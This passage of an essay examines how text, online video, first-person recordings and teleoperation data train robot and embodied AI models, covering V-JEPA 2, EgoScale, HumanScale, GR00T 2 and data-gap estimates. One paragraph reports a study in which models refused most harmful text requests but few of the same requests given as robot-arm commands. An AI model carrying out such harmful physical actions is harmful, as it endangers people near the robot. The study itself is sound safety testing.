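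The largest unfairness is that most of these simulators stop the world while the model thinks. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), a report from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives Astra's average as 18.56 seconds per decision in the run that scored 74.8%, compared with about 0.12 seconds for the fast version of GR00T 2, NVIDIA's specialised robot model. A person who grabs a hot handle is burned long before a model as slow as Astra chooses its first movement. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) gives 180 decisions as the standard limit for an attempt at a RoboLab task. An attempt that used all of them at Astra's average speed would take about 56 minutes.

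In a navigation test called RT-Safe, eight models reached the goal about as often when the world kept moving as when it paused, but they had 12 times as many collisions. The share of runs that were both successful and safe fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. Less thinking would reduce accuracy only slightly on some tasks. Astra scored 72.7% on RoboLab-120 at medium effort and 74.5% at a setting that took 2.6 times as long. But at that ratio, a medium-effort decision would still take around seven seconds.

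These differences rule out a precise ranking of language models against specialised policies, but they don't account for the main result. Language models completed many of these tasks without being trained on them, and sometimes completed more than the specialised policies did. A recipe or a pause is useful only to a system that has already learned a good deal about objects.

### How much of this comes from text

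None of these models learned from text alone. They take in images, and their makers do not publish what the training data contains, so it could also include video, simulations or recordings of robots. Many of the specialised policies start from a model already trained on images and text, so they are not a text-free comparison either.

With the same controls as Astra, a model of the previous generation succeeded in 0.88% of RoboDojo attempts, compared with Astra's 22.5%. The older model had also been trained on an enormous amount of text and could describe how to stack bowls, so learning from text was not enough for the task. Williams notes that Astra had already stood out for building three-dimensional computer models of houses and car transmissions. Better spatial reasoning probably accounts for much of the improvement, but outsiders cannot tell which data or training method produced it.

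The successes match what text contains. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, general models do best on tasks that depend on understanding an instruction, remembering earlier steps or combining known steps in a new order. They do worst at precise handling, contact between objects, and balance. Astra solved none of the 11 locomotion tasks in a broad test called RobotWorld. In another test, the best of nine models found the target object in 65% of attempts but completed the task in only 17%, mostly because it lost track of its own body. A written recipe gives the order of the steps and the names of the things involved, but not the force needed to free a sticking drawer or the position of the reader's arms.

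A model that can state a piece of knowledge may not act on it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes an experiment in which researchers gave six leading models harmful requests, first as text and then as instructions for a real robot arm that the model controlled. The models refused 72% of the written requests but only 18% of the robot trials. A model that can explain why nobody should pass a hot pan to a child therefore still needs to be tested on physical tasks.

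## What does recorded video add?

Video is plentiful and can fill some of the gaps that text leaves. People seldom write down that a cook glances at a handle before reaching for it, or that a full pan swings more slowly than an empty one, but a camera in the kitchen records both.

### How much video is online

YouTube does not publish the number of videos it holds, so researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimate it by guessing addresses. Zuckerman (2023), in *How big is YouTube?*, compares the method to dialling random phone numbers. If an area code has 10 million possible numbers and one call in 100 connects, about 100,000 of the numbers are in use. Each YouTube video has an 11-character code, which can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values. The team could test roughly 32,000 codes at once and found a video about once in 50,000 tries, so the total is roughly

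1.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (32,000 × 50,000) ≈ 11 billion

The inputs here are rounded. The team's own figure was 13.3 billion videos in late 2023, and TechSpot reported that it had risen to 14.8 billion by mid-2024. *TubeCensus* (2026) instead listed 106 million channels and sampled how many videos each one had. That gave 4.4 to 5.3 billion videos, about a third of the earlier estimates. Because the list leaves out many channels, this result is a lower bound and can't confirm or refute the earlier totals.

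Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* uses a mean video length of 615 seconds. At that length, 14.8 billion videos would total 9.1 × 10¹² seconds, or about 2.5 billion hours.

The mean length may now be too high. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) found that English videos averaged 635 seconds overall, but those uploaded in 2023 averaged only 460. The number of videos is certainly too low. Users uploaded more than 4 billion in 2023, and if they have kept up that pace, they have added about 10 billion since mid-2024, or another billion hours at six minutes each. A newer count is hard to make because YouTube increasingly blocks automated queries, which *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) attributes partly to companies scraping the site to train AI models.

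The table converts the 2.5 billion hours into tokens, for comparison with the roughly 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web.

| Way of cutting up the video | Tokens a second | Whole stock, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central guess, matched to text tokens | 22 | 200 |
| Gemini, default setting | 100 | 910 |
| V-JEPA 2, small frames, 4 a second | 512 | 4,700 |
| Cosmos | 125,000 | 1.1 million |

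YouTube therefore holds either less than half as many tokens as the text on the web or more than 2,000 times as many. Epoch AI's rate is meant to allow for compression, but it still ranges from 2 to 290 tokens a second.

Much of the footage has little to do with everyday life. The study behind the 14.8 billion figure found that 40% of videos were music tracks with no voice-over. In the English sample, only 12% of videos ran for more than 20 minutes, but the published distribution of lengths implies that they made up at least 59% of the total running time. YouTube's long videos include films, game streams and school board meetings.

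Home life is better represented among the short clips. The median video lasts 64 seconds, and only 14% have a professional set or background. Zheng and colleagues found that many uploaders seem to be filming for friends and family, and Zuckerman and McGrady call the site an "accidental archive" of everyday life. A one-minute clip can show someone draining pasta, but it is too short to show them cooking, eating and clearing away a meal.

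### Predicting pixels or predicting a summary

A model can learn from video by predicting the colour of every pixel in a missing part. This is hard when several futures are possible. If a hand is equally likely to move left or right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a half-transparent hand in both places. Modern video generators avoid this blur by producing one plausible future at a time, but they still have to fill in every visible detail, such as the bubbles in a pan of oil or the threads in a tea towel.

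The V-JEPA family predicts a summary of the missing part instead. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced the first version, which trained on this task alone. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the later version in detail. Software cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and removes some of them. A network called the encoder turns each remaining block into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, receives those lists and the positions of the missing blocks, and estimates the lists that the encoder would have produced for them. The loss is the average difference:

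loss = average of |predicted list − actual list| over the missing blocks

The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every block the same list. To prevent this, the training program uses a second copy of the encoder to compute the lists to be predicted. The second copy's weights slowly follow the first's, and the program never adjusts them to make the lists easier to predict.

In principle, the encoder learns to keep what helps with prediction, such as the path of a moving pan, and to drop what nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. But people can't read the model's prediction from a list of numbers. Jang (2026), a researcher at NVIDIA, argues for predicting pixels in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* because people can check a generated video of a cup tipping over. Jang also claims that a model that gets the video right must have learned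 the underlying physics. That is doubtful, since a model can also get a familiar scene right by imitating similar footage.

### A million hours of watching and 62 of acting

V-JEPA 2 trained on 22 million videos and images, including about 1.6 million hours of general YouTube videos and 134,000 hours of YouTube tutorials. A set of short clips of hands moving objects contributed only 168 hours but supplied 5.6% of the training samples, compared with 18.8% from the general videos. Based on the listed hours, training sampled each hour of the hand clips about 2,800 times as often as each hour of general video.

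Assran and colleagues measured how much several changes helped on six tests of recognising actions and objects:

- Going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy by 1.0 percentage point.
- Going from 300 million to 1 billion parameters raised it by another 1.5 points.
- In a separate comparison, selecting scenes from the general YouTube videos instead of using them unfiltered raised it by 1.4 points.

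Selecting videos therefore improved results slightly more than using eleven times as many. But the team selected scenes that resembled the training sets of several benchmarks, including three of the six tests, so some of the gain may come from footage that suited those three tests.

To predict the results of a robot's movements, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm steered by people. At each step the predictor received the current frame's summary, the gripper's position and the next movement, and learned to predict the next frame's summary. The recordings included failures, and nobody had labelled which attempts succeeded.

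The system plans from a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. It runs 800 possible movements through the predictor, keeps those whose predicted summaries are closest to the photograph's summary, and samples new movements near them. After ten rounds, it carries out the best movement, looks again and repeats the process. Choosing each movement takes 16 seconds.

The table shows success rates in one of the two laboratories, neither of which appears in the training recordings. Octo is a robot policy trained on more than a million robot recordings. Cosmos is NVIDIA's video generator, which the team adapted to the same arm.

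| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Each figure comes from ten attempts, so an 80% score is consistent with a true success rate of about 45% to 97%. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also supplied photographs of the intermediate steps, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. The three systems differ in design as well as data, so we can't tell how much of V-JEPA 2's lead came from training on video. The results do show that a robot can learn simple movements from very little robot data if another model has already learned to summarise what it sees.

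Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each movement, so picking up one object and putting it down took more than an hour. Pixel prediction has since become much more practical for robots. Jang describes DreamZero, a 2026 model that generates the coming frames and the robot's movements together, without searching through hundreds of candidate movements. It attempted tasks that no robot in its training data had performed, such as untying shoelaces and ironing. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of another robot or a person, with no record of the movements, improved its performance by 42%. Jang, who worked on DreamZero, says it usually attempts the right motion but does not carry it out accurately or reliably.

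Robot builders also use the summaries without the planning. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) feeds V-JEPA 2's summaries into an ordinary robot policy, along with the camera images and the arm's position.

### What will the cook do next?

Predicting a person's next action is a more direct test of whether video teaches everyday behaviour. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 contains 100 hours of cooking in 45 kitchens, filmed from the cook's point of view, with labels for 3,568 actions. The model receives a clip that ends one second before an action begins and outputs five guesses at that action. The score is the share of clips for which the right action is among the five, averaged so that rare actions count as much as common ones.

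V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier model, which had eight times as many parameters. For this test, the researchers trained only a small additional network on the labelled kitchen recordings. V-JEPA 2's accuracy rose steadily with model size, but fell when the model had to predict more than a second ahead.

Some of the remaining errors are reasonable guesses. In one clip, the cook was about to wash the sink, and the model's five candidates also included turning on the water. In another, the model predicted that the cook would put down a package of spices, but the package held tea. The method in *JFAA* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which won that year's EPIC-KITCHENS contest, builds on V-JEPA 2.1, the next version of the model. *TAP-JEPA* (2026) describes a similar method. Both methods leave the video model unchanged and train a small network on its predictions,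 which suggests that much of what helps to predict a cook's actions can be learned from general video.

### Did the models learn physics?

A model might predict actions well by recognising kitchens, without learning much about how objects behave. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests for that knowledge with 1,416 computer-generated videos about four principles: objects still exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through one another.

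The videos come in sets of four. In one set, two videos show a ball rolling towards a brick. In the possible version it hits the brick and changes course, and in the impossible version it rolls straight on. The other two videos have no brick, so rolling straight on is possible and changing course is not. A model therefore can't succeed by learning that one kind of motion is always impossible. Language models are asked whether a video is plausible. Video models are tested on surprise, measured as prediction error, which should be higher when something impossible happens.

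The older IntPhys test used the same idea in very simple scenes. The table compares it with the part of IntPhys 2 whose answers the researchers keep secret.

| | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos | Compressed frames | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| V-JEPA | Summaries | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Summaries | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language model) | Text | 56.4% | 56.1% |
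| People | | not recorded | 92.4% |

Models that predicted summaries solved the simple scenes, while those that predicted pixels did little better than guessing. V-JEPA did better on these scenes than V-JEPA 2, which had trained on far more video. On realistic scenes, every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The harder test also requires more memory, because the camera moves and objects stay out of sight for longer. The video models typically process only 16 to 32 frames at a time, and a model that no longer has the frames showing an object can't detect that the object should have reappeared. Some of the failures may therefore come from short memory rather than a failure to learn physics, though a household robot needs to keep track of hidden objects in either case. These scores date from mid-2025, and companies have since replaced the models several times, so the scores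 are weak evidence about what the best systems can do now.

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested video generators trained on simple animations of moving and colliding balls, so that each result could be checked against the laws of mechanics. The generators were nearly perfect when the balls' speeds and sizes fell within the range covered in training. Outside that range they failed, even with larger models and more data. They tended to copy the most similar training example, and they gave more weight to a ball's colour than to its speed.

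This makes them resemble the learner that only memorises, for which rare events are such a problem. Online video covers a far wider range of situations than the animations did, so most of what happens in a kitchen will be close to something in the training data. The errors are likely to come from unusual combinations, such as a heavy lid on a plastic bowl.

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test of video generators that uses film of real experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. A generator receives the start of a scene and continues it for five seconds, and a program compares the result with the real video. Even two takes of the same experiment differ slightly, so a score of 100% means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second take would be. The best generator in the original study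 scored about 30%, and the generators whose videos looked most realistic did not score highest.

### What a camera leaves out

Some of what a robot needs never reaches the lens. Suppose a man lifts a 1-kilogram glass jar between two fingers. Friction has to support its weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

*F* = *mg* / 2μ

where *m* is the mass, *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ describes how well skin grips glass. If μ is 0.5, the minimum is about 10 newtons. Pressing with 40 newtons would look the same on video, because the glass doesn't visibly give. A video of someone lifting an egg has the same gap, and there the extra force would break it. Seeing the jar slip would show that the grip was too weak, but people rarely let jars slip.

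Researchers try to recover some of the missing information from the pictures:

- Software can estimate the position of each finger joint from the image and follow it from frame to frame. This gives the path of the hand, though the estimate gets worse when an object hides the fingers, and it still doesn't include the force.
- A network can look at two successive frames and compress the change between them into a short code, from which a second network must reconstruct the later frame given the earlier one. The code then serves as a stand-in for the hidden action. It can also pick up changes that nobody in the scene caused by acting, such as a shaking camera.
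- Annotators or models can add captions such as "grasping the handle". Jang proposes using these in place of motor commands, so that the model learns what tends to follow when a person means to do something.

A robot then has to turn the predicted scene into commands for its own motors. Jang expects this to take more robot data as hands gain more joints, and says nobody yet knows how much. The robot may also be unable to copy a human movement. A person picks up a credit card by sliding a fingertip under its edge, while a simple gripper has to push the card to the edge of the table first. Jang hopes that a model trained mainly on video will need only a little data on touch and force, but no experiment has shown this yet.

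The missing actions are easier to infer in computer work. A screen recording shows the cursor, the menu that opened and the text that appeared, so it reveals most of what the user did. But stored files and logs often make the recording unnecessary.

Video is more valuable for learning to deal with people, because it records tone, timing and gesture, which a transcript leaves out. But it doesn't record what people want. A cook's hand moving towards a burner looks the same whether she means to turn it down or off. A camera across the room also doesn't show what she could see, which is one reason for using wearable cameras.

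People also choose when to film, so video has its own reporting bias. They record the birthday cake but not the washing-up afterwards, and people who know they are being filmed may behave differently. The 2.5 billion hours on YouTube amount to about 19 minutes for each of the 8 billion people alive, but more footage of the same kind would add far more birthdays than washing-up.

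## How far do first-person recordings and robot data go?

Researchers record what ordinary video misses by putting cameras on people's heads and logging the movements of robots that people steer by hand. The robot logs are exact but scarce. First-person video is much easier to collect, but it shows only where a person's hands went, and human hands differ from a robot's.

### Three ways to record a movement

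In teleoperation, a person moves a set of controls and the robot copies the motion. While the robot lifts a pan, for example, a computer saves the camera images, the angle of each joint and how far the gripper is open. A model then learns to predict the operator's next movements from the images and the robot's position.

According to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, the main advantage of data from human-operated robots is that it closely matches what the robot can do, because it came from that robot. But operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they produce poor examples of delicate work. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

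A handheld gripper lets people collect data without a robot. The collector holds a copy of the robot's gripper with a camera attached and uses it to pick up the pan, in any kitchen. Software later works out the gripper's path from the video. The recording doesn't show whether a real robot arm could have followed that path.

People recording with a worn camera use their own hands. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn such video into training data for a robot. Software first estimates how the camera moved, to separate the wearer's head movements from the hand movements. It then locates 21 points on each hand and converts them into angles for the 22 joints of a robot hand. Some projects add gloves that track the fingers, or extra cameras on the wrists.

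| Method | Records directly | Software estimates | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Images, joint angles, gripper opening | Little | Touch, natural speed |
| Handheld gripper | Close-up images | Path of the gripper | Joint angles of an arm, force |
| Worn camera | The wearer's view | Positions of hands and fingers | Touch, force |

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest set of teleoperation recordings at the time was about one year long and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, he concluded, collecting a robot data set to match ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

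The estimate for text is reasonable. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would read about 130 million words a year, or about 13 trillion words (17 trillion tokens) in 100,000 years. The largest training sets of 2024 were roughly that size.

The conclusion about robots is much less certain, because it also assumes that:

- an hour of robot recordings is worth as much as an hour of reading;
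- a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model (Goldberg expects it to need more, as he said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025));
- companies will go on collecting one year of data per year;
- recordings of people can't replace robot recordings.

Goldberg defended the last assumption by arguing that software can't recover precise finger and object positions from flat video. He also estimated that YouTube holds only about 35,000 years of footage. The estimate of 2.5 billion hours equals about 285,000 years, roughly eight times as much.

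He proposes putting robots to work sooner. Engineers would combine learned models with older, hand-designed control methods to make the robots reliable enough to sell, and the robots would then collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the largest teleoperation set, but data from sorting packages contains very little about kitchens.

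The roboticist Chris Paxton replied to an earlier talk by Goldberg in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. Paxton took as his target 2 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for the language model Llama 2. He assumed that a robot records ten frames a second and that each frame contains only one useful token, because most frames repeat the one before:

2 × 10¹² tokens ÷ 10 a second ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 6,300 years

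Robots are also sometimes idle or record nothing useful, so he raised this to 70,000 robot-years. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years. He then assumed that simulated data could cut the requirement by a factor of ten and human video by another factor of ten, which would reduce the fleet's time to 0.7 years.

The fleet shortens the wait, but Paxton's target is still 700 robot-years of data. That is about 260 times the 23,500 hours (2.7 years) of teleoperation that NVIDIA used for its robot model GR00T 2. The two factors of ten are guesses, and multiplying them is valid only if robots learn different things from simulation and human video. Paxton acknowledged that this could be wrong if the hard part of robotics is the contact between a gripper and its surroundings.

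Roboticists still disagree about whether data will solve robotics. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate on the question between six leading researchers in Atlanta in May 2025. Since then, several teams have measured how much human recordings can contribute.

### Twenty thousand hours of hands

The EgoScale team, led by researchers at NVIDIA, collected 20,854 hours of first-person video covering 6,015 tasks in 9,869 places. Only about a tenth of the video came from homes, while shops, clothing businesses and repair services each supplied more.

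Researchers trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video. Each model learned to predict the wearer's wrist and finger movements from an image and a written instruction. The researchers then trained each model on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks: rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a pack, using tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000.

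Every model in that comparison also received 100 robot demonstrations of each task, or 20 for the shirt. In a separate experiment, the team filmed people and a robot doing 344 similar tabletop tasks with matching cameras, producing about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. A model trained on the 20,000 hours and then on this matched set needed only one robot demonstration of a new task, plus 100 human ones for each object. It folded a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrewed water bottles in 55%. Models whose training left out either dataset failed.

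So 4 hours of robot data were enough to connect what the model had learned about human hands to one robot's motors, at least for tasks built from familiar motions. The improvement from 0.30 to 0.71 did not depend on those 4 hours, because the researchers left the matched stage out of that test.

### A formula that must bend

Zheng and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted hand movements in videos it had not seen. They fitted a log-linear curve to the results:

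L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

L is the average squared error, and D is presumably in thousands of hours, although the paper defines it as the number of hours. If D were in hours, the loss would reach zero at about 3,000 hours and −0.006 at 20,000, but a squared error can't be negative. Rounding in the two constants is too small to explain the problem. With D in thousands of hours, the loss falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

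Even then, the line reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the improvement must slow before that. Because the published constants are heavily rounded, the line could reach zero anywhere from 0.8 million to 18 million hours. The lowest possible error is above zero, because two cooks reach for the same pan along different paths and the software makes mistakes in estimating their hand positions.

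The log-linear curve fits the five measurements almost perfectly, but a power law through the same endpoints stays within 3% of it across the measured range. At a million hours, the power law gives a loss of about 0.008 and the log-linear curve 0.003.

The researchers reported "no evidence of diminishing returns" within their range and did not extrapolate beyond it. Returns are constant only per doubling of the data, so an extra hour at 10,000 hours adds a tenth as much as one at 1,000. The completion score rose by about 0.095 with each doubling. That rate can't continue past around 170,000 hours, where the score would reach its maximum of 1.

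### An hour of people against an hour of robots

EgoScale shows that human recordings help a robot, but it does not show whether robot recordings would help more. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. The researchers trained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another of the same design on 5,000 hours of teleoperated robot recordings. They then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks, and tested how well the models predicted a robot's movements in new recordings of those tasks and in 25 tasks that neither model had practised.

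On the practised tasks, the loss was similar after training on human video (0.0067) and robot data (0.0071). On the new tasks, it was 0.0204 after human video and 0.0254 after robot data. The loss after robot training stayed near 0.025 whether the model had seen 100 hours or 5,000, while the loss after human training fell steadily as the hours increased.

One reason is that people work faster. A hundred hours of the human video contained about 45,000 movement sequences, or roughly one every 8 seconds, while a hundred hours of robot data contained 8,000, or one every 45 seconds. The human video also covered more places and objects, partly because the team had selected it for variety. The result favours varied human video over the teleoperation available to the team, but does not show that human movements are inherently better training material.

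The abstract of *HumanScale* exaggerates the advantage of human video over robot data. It reports that "with the same amount of pretraining data", human video produced a 24% lower loss and success rates 52.5% and 90% higher on a real robot. The detailed results show that these figures compare human video with no such pretraining. Compared with robot data, human video produced about 20% lower loss on new tasks, and the team did not run that comparison on a real robot.

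Many of the same researchers later compared success rates as well as losses. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used RoboTwin, a simulated test with 50 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. After 5,000 hours of either kind of data and 50 demonstrations of each task, the model trained on human video succeeded in 52.3% of attempts against unfamiliar backgrounds, compared with 45.6% for the model trained on robot data. Even 1,000 hours of human video did better (48.2%) than 5,000 hours of robot data. Robot data did slightly better only at 100 hours.

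Goldberg left human video out of the estimate, and these results are good evidence against doing so. But every model in these comparisons was later trained on robot demonstrations of the tasks, so the results show only which data better prepares a model for that training.

### Variety or hours?

How much an extra hour of data helps also depends on what the existing data already covers. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using more than 40,000 demonstrations recorded with handheld grippers. Success in unfamiliar places rose roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data, while more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people then used this result to collect data for two more tasks in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded about 90% of the time in new places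 with new objects.

Open-HumanWAM reports a similar pattern in general first-person video. It compares two series of training sets, each growing from 100 hours to the same 5,000-hour collection. In the first series, variety grew with length, so the 100-hour set covered only 62 tasks in 222 places. In the second, even the 100-hour set covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 places. The success rate rose faster in the first series. When the test used unfamiliar backgrounds, each tenfold increase in hours added nearly 5 percentage points more than it did in the second.

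The researchers conclude that developers should increase variety and hours together. But both series end with the same 5,000 hours, so one line is steeper mostly because it starts from a worse result. With 100 hours of data, the narrow set gave a result roughly 8 points worse than the varied one. A developer who can record only 100 hours should therefore record a few minutes each of many tasks, in as many homes as possible.

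Raw hours are also a poor measure because a collection's advertised length can be about twice its usable length. The team started with 104,289 hours of video and kept exactly 50,000. They removed clips in which the hands were out of view, the estimated positions jumped about, or the hands stayed still for too long. They kept only 45% of the internet video, which made up most of the collection, but 98% of one set that came with detailed hand tracking. They may have cut some of the video just to reach a round number.

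In this experiment, the robot learned little it could use from video without the hand positions. When the model was trained only to predict the next frames of 1,000 hours of video, its later success rate against unfamiliar backgrounds stayed near 13%, even with longer training. When it also had to predict hand movements for half of the same video, its success rate reached 35% after the same number of training steps and continued to rise.

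### What the extra hours improve

Human recordings mainly help a robot cope with unfamiliar surroundings. The Open-HumanWAM team tested this with a version of its model that first generates the next video frames and then computes the movements. The team trained all the versions below on the same robot demonstrations.

| Human recordings | Same scene as the demonstrations | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
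|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 87.4% to 89.0% | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 50,000 hours | 87.4% to 89.0% | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In the familiar scene, human video made almost no difference. In the hardest condition, using 500 times as much human video doubled the success rate, a gain of about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, reaching 90% success would take around 40 billion hours of human video, more than 15 times all the video on YouTube.

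Developers can also improve models in ways other than adding hours of video. The team's best model later reached 84.6% in the hardest condition. It had been trained on robot and human data together, given a picture of the desired result, and trained on images with altered colours and lighting. Because several things changed at once, it's unclear which mattered most, but the improvement was larger than another thousandfold increase in human video would have given if the earlier trend had continued.

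A test on a real robot showed the same pattern. Two models were trained on 50 robot demonstrations of each task, such as stacking cups or folding a towel, then tested with a different tablecloth and lighting. The model without pretraining on human video completed only one of 40 attempts, while the model pretrained on 50,000 hours of it completed 27.

### Tasks nobody has demonstrated

People will often ask a household robot to do something nobody has demonstrated to it. Open-HumanWAM tested a real robot on 20 tasks without demonstrations, giving the model a picture of the desired result for each. With 14,618 hours of robot data, the model succeeded in 20.0% of attempts. Adding 15,900 hours of human video raised the success rate to 26.0%, and adding 45,900 hours raised it to 30.5%.

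The gain is probably real, since each version made 200 attempts, but it was uneven across tasks. Success at shaking a bottle rose from 60% to 90%, while success at lifting a block fell from 80% to 30%. With only ten attempts at each task, some of these changes are due to chance. The robot never opened a hardcover book, put something in a closed drawer or plugged in a cable, whichever data the model had trained on.

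Human video made up about three quarters of the combined data, and the researchers suspected that it was crowding out the robot recordings. They trained another version with equal amounts of each in every batch. Success on the ten hard tasks rose from 19% to 27%, but on the ten easy ones it fell from 42% to 31%, so the overall rate dropped slightly.

Robot data seems to matter more when the robot has no chance to practise. In simulation, the team tested the model on a type of robot it had never controlled. Raising the robot data from 2,005 to 14,618 hours increased success from 2.8% to 11.5%. Adding 45,900 hours of human video then raised it only to 13.9%. Further gains may have been harder by then, but the result with practice was the opposite: an hour of human video helped more than an hour of robot data.

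### Towards a million hours

The largest projects now combine all three kinds of recording. NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 in November 2026. According to 易, its training data included about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. Like DreamZero, the model predicts images and movements together, so it can learn from video that has no motor commands. As NVIDIA increased the amount of human video, the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

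NVIDIA also tried GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not performed before. It succeeded in 40% of attempts with no demonstrations, and in 95% after five demonstrations of each task, which take less than three minutes to record. In a chemistry laboratory, a robot learned to line a funnel with filter paper and wet it, and succeeded 65% of the time. Its training included general recordings of its own movements, but only humans demonstrated the funnel task.

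Other projects have more hours of video. *Open-HumanWAM* reports that Dyna-2 was trained on a million hours of first-person video, and that its predictions of a robot's movements kept improving along a regular curve. The robot's performance also improved after it had practised the tasks. Human-1M also has about a million hours. HumanNet, the main source of video for *HumanScale* and *Open-HumanWAM*, is a similar size, but about a fifth of it is third-person video.

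The table gives the sizes of some of these collections in Goldberg's unit, years of continuous recording. The sizes of the four public collections come from *HumanScale*.

| Collection | What it contains | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Teleoperation in 564 scenes | 350 | 0.04 |
| AgiBot World | Teleoperation by a fleet of 100 robots | 2,976 | 0.3 |
| GR00T 2, robot part | Teleoperation | 23,500 | 2.7 |
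| Ego4D | Daily life, 931 camera wearers | 3,670 | 0.4 |
| Egocentric-100K | Factory work, 14,228 workers | 100,405 | 11 |
| GR00T 2, human part | First-person video | 403,000 | 46 |
| Dyna-2 | First-person video | 1,000,000 | 114 |

By this measure, teleoperation data is still almost as far behind text as Goldberg said. But his 100,000-year comparison overstates how much robot data is needed. Models learn much of what they need from people, so a robot may need only five demonstrations to learn a task.

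The largest collections don't always have the most useful recordings. Egocentric-100K is 27 times as long as Ego4D, but it consists of factory work, so after the first few thousand hours it may add little about life at home.

### Touch, long jobs and other people

None of the main collections reliably records how hard a hand is pressing. Finger positions help somewhat. When the EgoScale team trained a model on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Some models, such as Being-H0.8, now learn from touch as well as images, but hundreds of thousands of hours of ordinary video contain no touch readings.

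Long jobs are difficult because small failure rates compound over many steps. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish a 20-step job in only 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). GR00T 2, combined with a reasoning model that plans the steps and checks the results, successfully assembled three kinds of toy in 97–98% of attempts. That is impressive for assembly, but far more can go wrong in a home.

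Long jobs also require memory. On the RoboDojo tasks that depend on remembering earlier observations, a model trained on 50,000 hours of human video succeeded only 6% of the time. Its developers blame its simple design, which has no dedicated memory, and they are probably right that more recordings would not fix this. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes RoboTTT, an NVIDIA method that lets a robot model use about a thousand times as much recent experience as other leading systems.

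The same model did even worse with instructions outside its practice set, succeeding in only 1.5% of the tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark that required it to follow them. General language models do much better on RoboDojo overall, so knowledge from text and images may supply part of what the recordings lack.

The way researchers prepare this data makes it less useful for learning to deal with people. The Open-HumanWAM filters remove long stretches in which the hands are still, because a robot learns little from them about handling objects. But a cook's hands may be still while she listens to a question, waits for someone to move or decides whether to accept help. Ego4D's recordings of daily life are more relevant, but its 3,670 hours from 931 people average about four hours per person, which is too little to learn how someone's habits change from one week to the next.

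## What do records of people's movements, choices and answers add?

Worn cameras show what people's hands do, but they usually follow each person for only a few hours. Other records cover far more people, or follow the same people for much longer. Cars with sensors track everyone on the road around them, apps log taps and purchases, psychologists record every choice their volunteers make, and survey researchers store answers. These records reduce each person to a few numbers or words, so they need little storage and little computing power to train on. But they leave out most of what the person could see or wanted at the time.

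### Movements on the road

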